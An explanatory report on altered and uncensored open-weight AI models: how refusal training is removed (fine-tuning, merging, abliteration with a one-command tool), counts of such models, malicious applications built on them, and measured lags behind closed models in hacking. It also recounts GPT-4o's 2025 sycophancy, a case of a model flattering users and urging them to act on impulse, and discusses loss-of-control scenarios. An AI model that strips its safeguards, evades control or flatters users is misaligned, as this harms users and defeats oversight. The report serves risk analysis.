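# Do altered open-weight AI models beyond the reach of public pressure matter for catastrophic risk?

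## What are derivative open-weight models, and why does public pressure miss them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A derivative model is one made from another model by further training, merging, compression or a similar change. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released open-weight models, and other people have built many derivatives of them, typically sharing them through public repositories such as Hugging Face. Much of this work is useful and routine, such as making a model that handles a minority language better, drafts legal documents or runs on a laptop. Some of it undoes the training that made the original model refuse dangerous requests.

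When a well-known company's chatbot behaves badly, the company usually hears about it and has reasons to act. No one faces the same pressure over a derivative that an anonymous account posted online. People disagree about how much this matters for catastrophic risk, given that the best open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed ones.

### Weights and how people alter them

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who receives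 them gets the model without paying to develop it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. People use the model through an app or a programming interface, where the developer can watch for abuse, ban accounts and change the model quickly. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private, so their models are not open source in the usual sense and outsiders cannot rebuild them from scratch. Outsiders can still repurpose them, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to the weights as the part of openness that matters most for governance.

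The common ways of making a derivative are these:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on a further set of examples, usually a far smaller one, to teach the model a specialism or change its habits.
- An adapter is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning. The maker leaves the original weights alone and trains a small extra set that works alongside them. The best-known technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is within reach of a skilled developer with a single server.
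- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, often with no further training at all.
- Quantization stores each weight with less numerical precision, so that the model fits on smaller and cheaper hardware at some cost in quality.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. It needs only the outputs, so a closed model can act as the teacher.

A base model and everything descended from it form a lineage. Many lineages include uncensored models, which are derivatives from which someone has deliberately removed the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says there are thousands on Hugging Face. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when the data is ordinary and harmless, according to research cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*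 (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

Reputational pressure is the loss of users, revenue or standing that pushes a named developer to fix or withdraw a misbehaving model. OpenAI faced this pressure in the spring of 2025 and later published a timeline.

On 24 and 25 April the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, which researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists effects worse than flattery: the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

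Complaints came quickly. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the behaviour and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. Several journalists who wanted to write about it had already contacted the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's published specification for its models, which has a section against sycophancy.

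By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's statement of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The faulty update was gone about five days after the first users received it.

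It is hard to say how much of this was due to outside pressure. OpenAI's timeline attributes the reversal to early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and the company might have reversed course without any press coverage. But its own testing had let the update through. The automated evaluations looked good, though none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway. The wish to please users had probably helped cause the problem, since the company suspects that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model more agreeable. Public use then exposed what the tests had missed, and led OpenAI to commit to testing for sycophancy before future launches and to letting behaviour problems block a release.

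### What an anonymous derivative lacks

Suppose someone using a pseudonym uploads a derivative with a comparable or worse fault. For the GPT-4o sequence to repeat, people would have to notice the fault, their complaints would have to reach an owner with something to lose, and that owner would have to be able to change the copy everyone uses.

Even noticing bad behaviour is harder with a derivative. Half a billion people were using one service, and its owner could see how they used it. People download a derivative in small numbers and run it on their own machines, where neither its maker nor the original developer sees what happens. Many users of an uncensored model would not complain anyway, because they downloaded it for the behaviour that would cause a scandal in the press.

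Open-weight models also often pass through many parties and several jurisdictions, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that this makes it difficult to settle who is accountable for a harm. The original developer can prohibit certain uses in its licence, but this has limited effect. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade. Licence restrictions also do not reliably carry over when people re-upload altered versions.

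A pseudonymous maker who gives the model away has no subscriptions and little reputation to lose. Bengio and colleagues similarly observe that thieves of closed models would escape the "reputational, legal, or commercial constraints" that lead frontier companies to deploy their models safely. The maker of a derivative is in much the same position reputationally and commercially, but has usually stolen nothing and may still face legal consequences if the police can identify them.

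The last gap, the lack of a central copy, affects famous developers too. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI has its reputation and substantial revenue at stake in both cases, but it could reverse only the first release. A hosting platform can delist a model, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies that people have stored or rehosted elsewhere remain. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but it reaches only those who choose to install it.

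Public pressure can still reach many derivative models. A hospital supplier that builds a product on a fine-tuned model, for example, has customers, a reputation and probably a regulator. Public pressure misses the derivatives whose makers and hosts lose little or nothing when the models behave badly in public. The boundary is blurred because the big hosting platforms also have reputations, and a bad enough story about a model could well lead one of them to take it down.

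### Two routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties, comparable society-wide damage, or humans losing control of AI systems. The term is common but not fully settled, and Bengio and colleagues' long glossary has no entry for it. The definition used here excludes some grave harms. For example, Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

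Misuse is the simpler of the two routes because it requires only that a capable model comply when someone asks for help making a pathogen or crippling a power grid. Uncensored models are made to comply with such requests.

The other route is a model that acts harmfully without being asked to. This requires a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, not just the ability to do so. The most extreme outcome of this route is what Bengio and colleagues define as a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The two routes can combine, for instance if someone deliberately trains a destructive aim into a model and then leaves it to run unattended.

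The case that misuse is a problem specific to open weights is much stronger than the case that loss of control is. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. The lack of evidence shows that the question is under-researched, but it is a poor guide to how large the risk is.

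### Nuisance or serious channel

The frontier means the most capable models at a given date, and at present those models are closed. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and the first open-weight model matching it. Both sides of this dispute accept that the lag exists but draw opposite conclusions from it.

Those who see derivatives as a nuisance think the lag behind closed models provides most of the protection. They focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. A model that repeats capabilities that are already easy to get adds very little. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and would apply only light measures to releases well below the frontier. They add that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who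 is likely to misuse them. Defenders get access to the stronger closed models first, and they can also adapt open-weight models to their own systems. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models.

Those who see these models as a serious channel for catastrophic risk reply that a lag delays a capability but doesn't prevent it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested leading models on hacking tasks in July 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found the open ones four to seven months behind. That gap is the preparation window, the time defenders have before a dangerous capability in closed models also appears in open ones. After that, the capability is available without the safeguards and nobody can recall it, which is why AISI describes the misuse risk from releasing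 dangerously capable models as "persistent and irreversible". Not every misuser needs to be skilled, because one professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download, as Tse and colleagues themselves stress. Özcan and colleagues refuse to take the clean record as evidence of safety.

As these examples suggest, few authors belong wholly to one side. Tse and colleagues offer arguments that support both. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models, produced their framework together. It nevertheless recommends that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

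Much of the disagreement is about which baseline to use for marginal risk. A derivative that arrives six months after the best closed model looks redundant if the baseline is everything the closed model can do. But closed models have refusals and monitoring, so the derivative may add a great deal to what a would-be poisoner can actually get from them. Bengio and colleagues also point out that when releases are repeated, each can look acceptable compared with the one before while the total risk climbs. Even a long preparation window helps only to the extent that defenders manage to use it.

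### Five conditions

A catastrophe through the unreached population would need all of the following at once.

1. Enough capability. The model must be able to carry out something catastrophic or give real help with it. The level that counts is the one people can reach by elicitation, which means drawing out abilities a model already has through prompting, tools or further training, so a test of the model as released can understate it. Measurements of the lag bear on this condition, as do trials of biological and cyber assistance from models without safeguards. So do attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a lineage from the start.

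2. A harmful user or a harmful disposition. For misuse, the evidence is what people are known to do with derivatives. For a model that acts on its own, it comes from experiments on whether traits pass from one model to another through distillation or fine-tuning, and from studies of which derivatives people go on to copy and build upon.

3. Persistence. Irreversible release nearly settles this for misuse, since the files stay available. A model acting on its own faces a much harder task. It has to stay in operation after people try to shut it down, which probably means finding servers and paying for them. Tests of self-replication and of long unsupervised operation are the relevant evidence.

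4. Enough computing power. The largest models need expensive hardware, though quantization and rented servers lower the bar. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the closed models it compared. Those figures rest on the developers' advertised prices. Someone running altered weights in private would have to find the hardware, and a model sustaining itself would have to go on paying for it. Hardware requirements and running costs therefore matter to both routes.

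5. Defences that fall short. Software patches, screening of DNA orders and outbreak detection can each stop an attempt that meets the other four conditions. The evidence here concerns how much defenders get done within the preparation window.

Tse and colleagues take a similar approach, using four dimensions: the environment where people deploy a model, the sources of threat, the model's capability, and society's resilience. They consider a release unacceptable when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same weights could therefore be tolerable in a well-prepared society but dangerous in another, or become dangerous later if defences weaken.

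## How many altered models are there, and what are they used for?

Nobody has directly counted the altered models beyond the reach of public pressure, because no one can tell from a model's web page whether its owner would care about a scandal. Researchers have instead counted uncensored models, which are the easiest of these to find because their makers usually advertise the missing safeguards in the model's name. The counts range from about 3,500 to 12,000, depending mostly on whether the researchers include copies.

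### The 10a Labs survey

The most detailed recent count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security firm 10a Labs that covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The team searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything published by 15 accounts known to be prolific. They found 17,727 candidate repositories. The survey counts repositories, which are pages that hold a model's files, so the same weights can be counted more than once.

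GPT-5 then sorted the candidates. It labelled 3,471 as original uncensored models, meaning the account had removed the safeguards itself. Another 8,164 were compressed redistributions (quantized copies of someone else's uncensored model), 547 were merges, and 178 were datasets for training models to misbehave. The remaining 30% were false hits.

No person checked a sample of GPT-5's labels, and 10a Labs did not measure how often they were wrong. This probably matters little for the broad totals, because a model with "uncensored" in its name and a compressed file format is easy to classify. It matters more for judgements about intent, such as whether an application is malicious.

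Some makers remove refusals by fine-tuning the model on examples that contain none, and some by merging it with a model that is already uncensored. Others use abliteration, which means editing the weights directly to suppress the internal signal that leads the model to refuse.

### Why deleting a model leaves copies

The 8,164 redistributions of 3,471 originals average 2.35 repackaged copies per original, which 10a Labs rounds to 2.4. The number varies a lot between originals. One account made 192 of the originals, and other people turned those into about 1,800 redistributions, more than nine for each. Without that account, the average falls to about 1.9.

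Each redistributed copy is a complete model that works without the original page. Suppose someone uploads an uncensored model to Hugging Face. A second account compresses it for gaming PCs, a third converts it for Apple laptops, and a fourth puts a copy on Ollama, a popular service for running models locally. If Hugging Face deletes the first page, the other three copies still work, as do any that people have already downloaded.

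Copies also spread to other hosts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched five smaller platforms for the uncensored models they had found on Hugging Face. They found 3,826 of the models, a third of the total, on at least one of these platforms. Many of the platforms mirror Hugging Face to make their catalogues more attractive, so a model can reach a new host without its maker doing anything.

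The removal of one account in the 10a Labs data comes close to a natural experiment. Triangle104 had published 936 compressed redistributions, 11% of the total, but the account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after the team finished collecting data. 10a Labs reports that copies of the models remain elsewhere. This is very plausible, because a redistributor mostly repackages other people's models, and the originals stay on their makers' pages. But the firm doesn't say how many of the 936 still have a compressed copy, or whether the platform or the owner took the account down.

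The same case suggests that hosts have some leverage. Three accounts, including Triangle104, made 52% of all the redistributions. The largest alone made 36%, and it takes requests from the public on a page with about 3,000 discussions. The third describes itself as part of the largest one's team, so the three may be two operations. 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the ecosystem, and acting against a few accounts would remove far more of the convenient copies than acting against over a thousand producers.

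The effect may not last long, because much of the work is semi-automated and about a thousand other accounts already do it. Hosts have also made limited use of their powers. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models they identified, and flagged models can still be downloaded. The platform acts only on user reports. When the researchers sent their findings to six platforms, two of the smaller ones promised improvements.

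### What automation did to the numbers

Removing a model's refusals used to require someone who understood its internals. In late 2025 a programmer released a free tool that does it with a single command. Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

The tool probably explains most, but not all, of this increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. Other methods produced the remaining 150 or so a month, which is still well above the old rate. The tool's actual share could be higher, because more than a third of all originals aren't labeled with the tool that made them. The number of producers also rose, from roughly 640 to over 1,055. About half of the tool's users published only one model, compared with 69–75% of fine-tuning users, so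 the tool seems to have created more repeat producers.

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report that month by the US public broadcaster NPR.

A fourfold rise in uploads does not imply a fourfold rise in danger, because removing refusals gives a model no new abilities and many of the new uploads must be near-duplicates. One account ran the tool on 72 families of base models in 79 days. The more important effect of automation may be to shorten the time between a model's release and the publication of an uncensored version, though none of these surveys measures that time.

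### Why the counts differ

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models, using data up to July 2025. They started with 17,104 models found through searches and mapped which models and datasets each one came from. They labelled about 2,400 models as censored or uncensored based on their descriptions, and trained a classifier to infer the labels of the rest from these relationships. This method can identify an uncensored model from its training data even if its description doesn't mention safeguards.

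Their definition is also broader, covering any model without proper safeguards, including ordinary base models that nobody trained to refuse, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1. Compressed copies make up 74.5% of their total. Without them, the count is 2,951, quite close to the 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs survey. The periods and definitions differ, so some of this agreement is luck, but the two studies differ much less than their headline numbers do.

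In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 repositories by searching names, tags and descriptions for keywords. One keyword was "roleplay", so the count will include some models made for fiction. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper (2025) mentions some 7,000 that anyone can find by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated".

| Source | Data up to | How they found the models | Count |
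|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Inference from family relationships | 11,598, including copies and some base models |
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | 8,608 repositories |
| Casper | November 2025 | Two search words | About 7,000 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords and known accounts, sorted by GPT-5 | 3,471 originals; 12,182 with copies and merges |
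| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |

Two studies tested whether these models comply with unsafe requests, as their labels suggest. Sokhansanj gave unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The 80.0% figure is from the peer-reviewed article of October 2025, while 10a Labs quotes 74.1%, from the September preprint. Lin and colleagues used 55 harmful prompts and found compliance rates of 69.3% for uncensored models and 23.1% for censored ones.

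So the "uncensored" label is mostly accurate, though plenty of these models still refuse some requests. These tests measure only whether a model agrees to help, and a model can agree to help with a weapon and then give instructions that don't work.

### A small part of a large ecosystem

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The platform then hosted 1.88 million models of all kinds, including image and speech models. The uncensored originals, copies and merges that 10a Labs found would be about 0.65% of that total, which is clearly a small share even though the dates don't match exactly.

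Repackaging is also ordinary practice. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations which mainly convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. One of them, a community that converts models for Apple computers, is also the fourth-largest redistributor of uncensored models in the 10a Labs data. Restricting redistribution is therefore harder than it looks, because a host that limited all repackaging would affect many legitimate users. It would have to tell uncensored copies apart from the rest.

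Most uncensored models come from a few model families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models and their derivatives. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were built on Alibaba's Qwen models and 11% on Meta's Llama models. These figures exclude repackaged copies and anything with five or fewer downloads.

The uncensored population is more evenly split. Shares reported by 10a Labs imply that Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of it. The split partly reflects older models, since Llama dominated in 2024, but Western base models still made up about half of new uncensored repositories in early 2026. The firm thinks producers choose Qwen because it is widely available, not because it is Chinese. The concentration in two families would matter a good deal if harmful traits pass from a base model to its descendants, because a fault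 in one family could then reach thousands of derivatives.

The uncensored counts miss many models beyond the reach of public pressure, since an anonymous derivative that isn't uncensored can still have nobody who would fix a fault. The counts also include a few products whose makers do have a brand. Venice.ai, a commercial service, paid for an uncensored version of a Mistral model and promotes the model's low refusal rate, so the reputation it has to protect is for not refusing. Community accounts have redistributed that model 73 times.

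### Most of them are small

The number of parameters, or weights, in a model is a rough guide to its power. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop or a gaming graphics card. Open models in general show a similar pattern, with models under 10 billion parameters accounting for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known large open models, has 671 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many as an 8-billion-parameter model.

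The typical uncensored model is therefore much weaker than the best open-weight model. AISI's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks applies to the leading ones, so most uncensored models must be further behind. This is one of the better arguments for calling them a nuisance, because thousands of small models that will write erotica or insult people don't give anyone a model that can help design a pathogen.

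But for catastrophic risk, the most capable altered models matter more than the typical one, since a single uncensored copy of a very capable model would be enough. Sokhansanj found that removing safeguards worked about as well on large models as on small ones, with some 14-billion-parameter versions complying as often as 70-billion-parameter ones. DeepSeek models are also often the base for altered models in the 10a Labs data, though these may well be the smaller versions.

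Size does limit how many people can run such a model. Longpre and colleagues report that the mean size of models downloaded in 2025 was about 20 billion parameters, while the median was 406 million. They infer that a minority of power users have moved to very large models while most people's hardware has improved only modestly. A determined group could run very large models by renting servers.

### What people build with them

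10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools make up 16% each. The rest include coding assistants and 92 projects for erotic role-play or stories. Nine of the applications are dedicated malware generators.

The firm classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that the developer designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, because their functions could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It classed none as benign, which seems too strict, since some people may only want a program that summarises documents without lecturing them.

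An earlier, smaller search found a lower malicious share. Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues reviewed GitHub projects by hand and found 229 that used uncensored models. They considered most of these benign and 14 (6%) malicious, all for erotic role-play or stories. The difference between this 6% and 10a Labs' 25% could reflect real change, since the 10a Labs data runs several months later. It could equally come from different search terms, a broader definition of malice or errors by the automated classifier. The 25% is best treated as a rough estimate that depends heavily on definitions.

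Websites aimed at the public look somewhat worse. Lin and colleagues confirmed 52 web applications running on uncensored models, of which 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users according to its Discord page, and users have reportedly written prompts describing child sexual abuse. Nearly half of the 52 sites were breaking the licences of the models they used commercially, which suggests that licences do little to deter this kind of developer.

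The researchers also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings involving uncensored models. Most promoted tools for malicious code, hacking or erotic role-play. In the others, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for a paid criminal chatbot.

The makers' own descriptions of their models are consistent with this. Lin and colleagues used the models' tags and descriptions to sort them into ten categories by function. The most common were general uncensored content and several kinds of sexual material. Offensive cybersecurity appeared in the tags or descriptions of 413 models, under 4%. None of the ten categories concerned biological or chemical weapons. This is mildly reassuring about what most makers intend, but it is little evidence about rare users with worse intentions. A general-purpose model needs no special label to answer a question about pathogens,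 and someone planning a poisoning would be unlikely to advertise it.

People also have decent reasons for wanting these models. An AI security executive told NPR that they help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and an academic who studies terrorism said that police could use them to simulate attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated removal tool, compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. He fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. He is also working to keep his tool available in case platforms start taking such models down.

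The number of new applications seems to depend more on how easy the models are to use than on how many models are available. New applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before the removal tool existed and at about the time Ollama was maturing. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and 30% of the applications use one family of uncensored models that Ollama offers by default. Uncensored models that nobody has made easy to use get little visible use, although a skilled attacker could still use them.

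### Downloads are not users

Repositories are fairly easy to count, but downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand explain that automated systems inflate the totals by repeatedly fetching the same small models. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of people counts as a single download. Longpre and colleagues reduce the inflation from repeated downloads by counting one download per user per day, but they still describe their figures as a proxy for use. Sokhansanj adds that the public data has no per-user figures and that some uncensored repositories don't show downloads at all.

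Average downloads can be misleading because a few models account for much of the total. The 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues identified averaged 15,461 downloads each, but only about 8% had passed 10,000. The ten most downloaded account for nearly half of all downloads, and most of those are ordinary releases, such as Mistral-7B and GPT-Neo, that happen to lack safeguards. The 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found had about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to likes) in total, or around seven each.

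None of the studies could measure how many people actively use uncensored models, because people run them on their own machines. 10a Labs did not cover private repositories, self-hosted files or Chinese platforms such as ModelScope, and researchers have no way to count copies saved on personal hard drives.

The largest gap in the evidence is about harm, where most of what exists is anecdotal. In one case, which NPR took from the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a Trump Tower. The case doesn't show whether the AI's answers were correct, or whether they contained anything the person could not have found with a search engine. Similarly, a malware generator on GitHub proves that someone wanted to build one, but the repository holds no record of any victims.

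## How far do open-weight models trail the frontier?

Making a highly capable altered model requires a capable open-weight model to start from. In measurements published in 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly two to seven months. The estimates vary partly because researchers used different tests and partly because they calculated the lag in different ways.

### Counting the months

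Researchers measure the lag as the time between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which places models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

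By 3 December no open model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag drops when a better open model comes out and then grows by a day every day until the next one, so a lag quoted at release is a low point. Among the major releases that Raschka lists, the lag at release ranges from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

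The lag measures how long ago closed models were as capable as the best open ones are now. Nobody can use it to work out when open models will match today's closed ones, because that depends on future releases.

### Months and points

Researchers can also compare the scores of the best open and closed models on a single date. This gap in points can change a lot while the lag hardly changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, when the leading closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap grew from about 6 points to nearly 8, but the lag grew by only three days, because the date when a closed model first passed 151.6 points had not changed.

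The lag can also grow while the gap in points stays the same. If nobody released a new model for six months, the lag would grow by six months.

How far open models trail in points depends on both their lag in months and the speed of the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models that don't do this have gained only 6 points a year. An 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress at the faster rate and sixteen months at the slower one. So if open models stay the same number of months behind a frontier that is speeding up, they fall further behind in points.

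A gap in points also means little outside its own index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026. On the same firm's Progress Index, which Raschka used, the two models scored 368 and 337. Kimi, the open model, has 72% of Claude's score on the Intelligence Index and 92% on the Progress Index.

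### General ability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points (0 to 14). For January to May 2026 it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (7 to 11), which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag has not narrowed on Epoch's general index. It may not have widened either, since four months is well within the earlier margin of error and Epoch changed its method between the two studies. In 2025 Epoch measured how long open models took to reach each score level. For each day in the 2026 study, it measured how far back one had to go to find a closed frontier that was not clearly better than the best open model.

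The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up, and Epoch's rule is generous. Its scores are estimates, so it recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treats an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beats a closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag for 2026 would be six months. Dividing the 8-point gap by the frontier's rate of progress gives a similar figure, seven months, so four months is probably the low end.

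Different rules and indexes can also give quite different lags for the same model. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, while Raschka puts it 71 days behind.

Some people have nevertheless predicted that the lag will disappear. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a trend line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, did not take this projection very seriously. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's measurement of the lag was 93 days.

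### Hacking ability

AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from two sets of tests. One consists of 70 short security tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish on its own. In "The Last Ones", the range that AISI describes in most detail, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had never led the field in hacking, so its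 lag on this range was longer than seven months.

AISI gives the cyber ranges less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls halfway through one lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan.

AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has narrowed on AISI's measure. But the older figure comes from internal tests, and outsiders can do little to check the comparison. AISI also warns against extending the result to abilities other than hacking. The headline of Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) omits that the finding concerns hacking, although the article mentions it.

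Other groups get similar numbers. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind. Lyptus scores models by the length of task they can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the open models could complete tasks about half as long as the closed ones.

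*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the top open model by then, scored on Epoch's own hacking index where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range. It doesn't support the idea that the lag is still narrowing, but the tests differ too much for it to be strong evidence against AISI's result.

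The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as examiners do with students and exam questions. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)) chance of succeeding at a task with difficulty δ, which is one half when θ and δ are equal. CAISI then stretches the scale so that gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. A model that succeeds at a task half the time would succeed about 91% of the time if it gained 400 points.

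By this method, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. This puts the leading open model closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, but Epoch's two indexes suggest the opposite, so it is not yet clear whether open models are relatively strong or weak at hacking.

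Epoch AI has also tested visual and spatial reasoning, using photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, puts the lag on this test at about seven months.

| Source | Date | What the researchers tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | April 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
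| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Dborin | June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and ranges | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability and hacking | 6 months and 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
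| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 93 days |

### Kimi K3 and its several lags

A single model can trail the frontier by very different amounts on different tests. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In a preliminary assessment that month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the previous leading open model, but far worse than the best closed models.

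On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven of ten.

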